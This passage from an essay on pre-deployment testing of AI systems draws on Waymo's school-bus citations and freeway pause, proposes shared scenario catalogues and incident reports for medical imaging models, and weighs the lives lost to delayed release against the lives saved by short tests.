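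Suppose Waymo had installed its August 2025 release on a random half of its cars for the period in which it received 12 citations at school buses. It would probably have received about six, all for cars with the new release, since Waymo reports that the old one did not have the fault. If both versions had been equally likely to receive citations, the chance of all six going to cars with the new one would have been 1 in 64. That would have been a strong early warning, with half as many cars running the faulty release. The trial would have found the fault only if someone had been recording violations as well as crashes.

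Medicine could adopt the idea of scenario catalogues from driving. A UN task force on sharing information about scenarios plans to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A similar catalogue for chest X-rays would list cases such as collapsed lungs without drains and pneumonia on ordinary scans, with enough images of each for a useful test. Hospitals would have to pool rare cases and protect patients' privacy. An independent body should also keep some images secret, or developers would soon train on them.

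Public incident reports would help too. The FDA has a public database of problems with medical devices, but it can't include failures that nobody notices, and tools the FDA never reviewed may fall outside the reporting system. A better scheme would record the model's version, its output and the eventual diagnosis, even when nobody was harmed. Vehicle recall reports have made similar near misses public.

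### Would more testing cost lives?

Extra tests take time, and delaying a system that is safer than current practice also harms people. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that releasing self-driving cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers would usually save more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked for flexibility in its comments on the draft global rules, while Consumer Reports (2026) argued for standards that regulators can enforce.

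The objection is right about some tests. Suppose a sepsis model would prevent 120 deaths a year, or 10 a month. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance it has learned a proxy that would cause 60 deaths before anyone noticed, and that a particular test would find it. The test would then prevent six deaths on average. That justifies delaying deployment by a week, which would lead to about 2.3 deaths, but not by a month, which would lead to 10.

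Many of the most informative tests take less than a week once the cases exist. A hospital can run a model on a few dozen old X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs in an afternoon, and an engineer can delete the signs from several hundred simulated scenes overnight. Regulators could reasonably require tests of this size before release and leave larger trials for a gradual rollout, when patients and passengers are already getting some of the benefit. But if an early result suggests that the model is following a proxy in cases where people could die, regulators should require the larger trials before release too.

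Skipping the tests can also cause delays. After its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, including where they had been working well.
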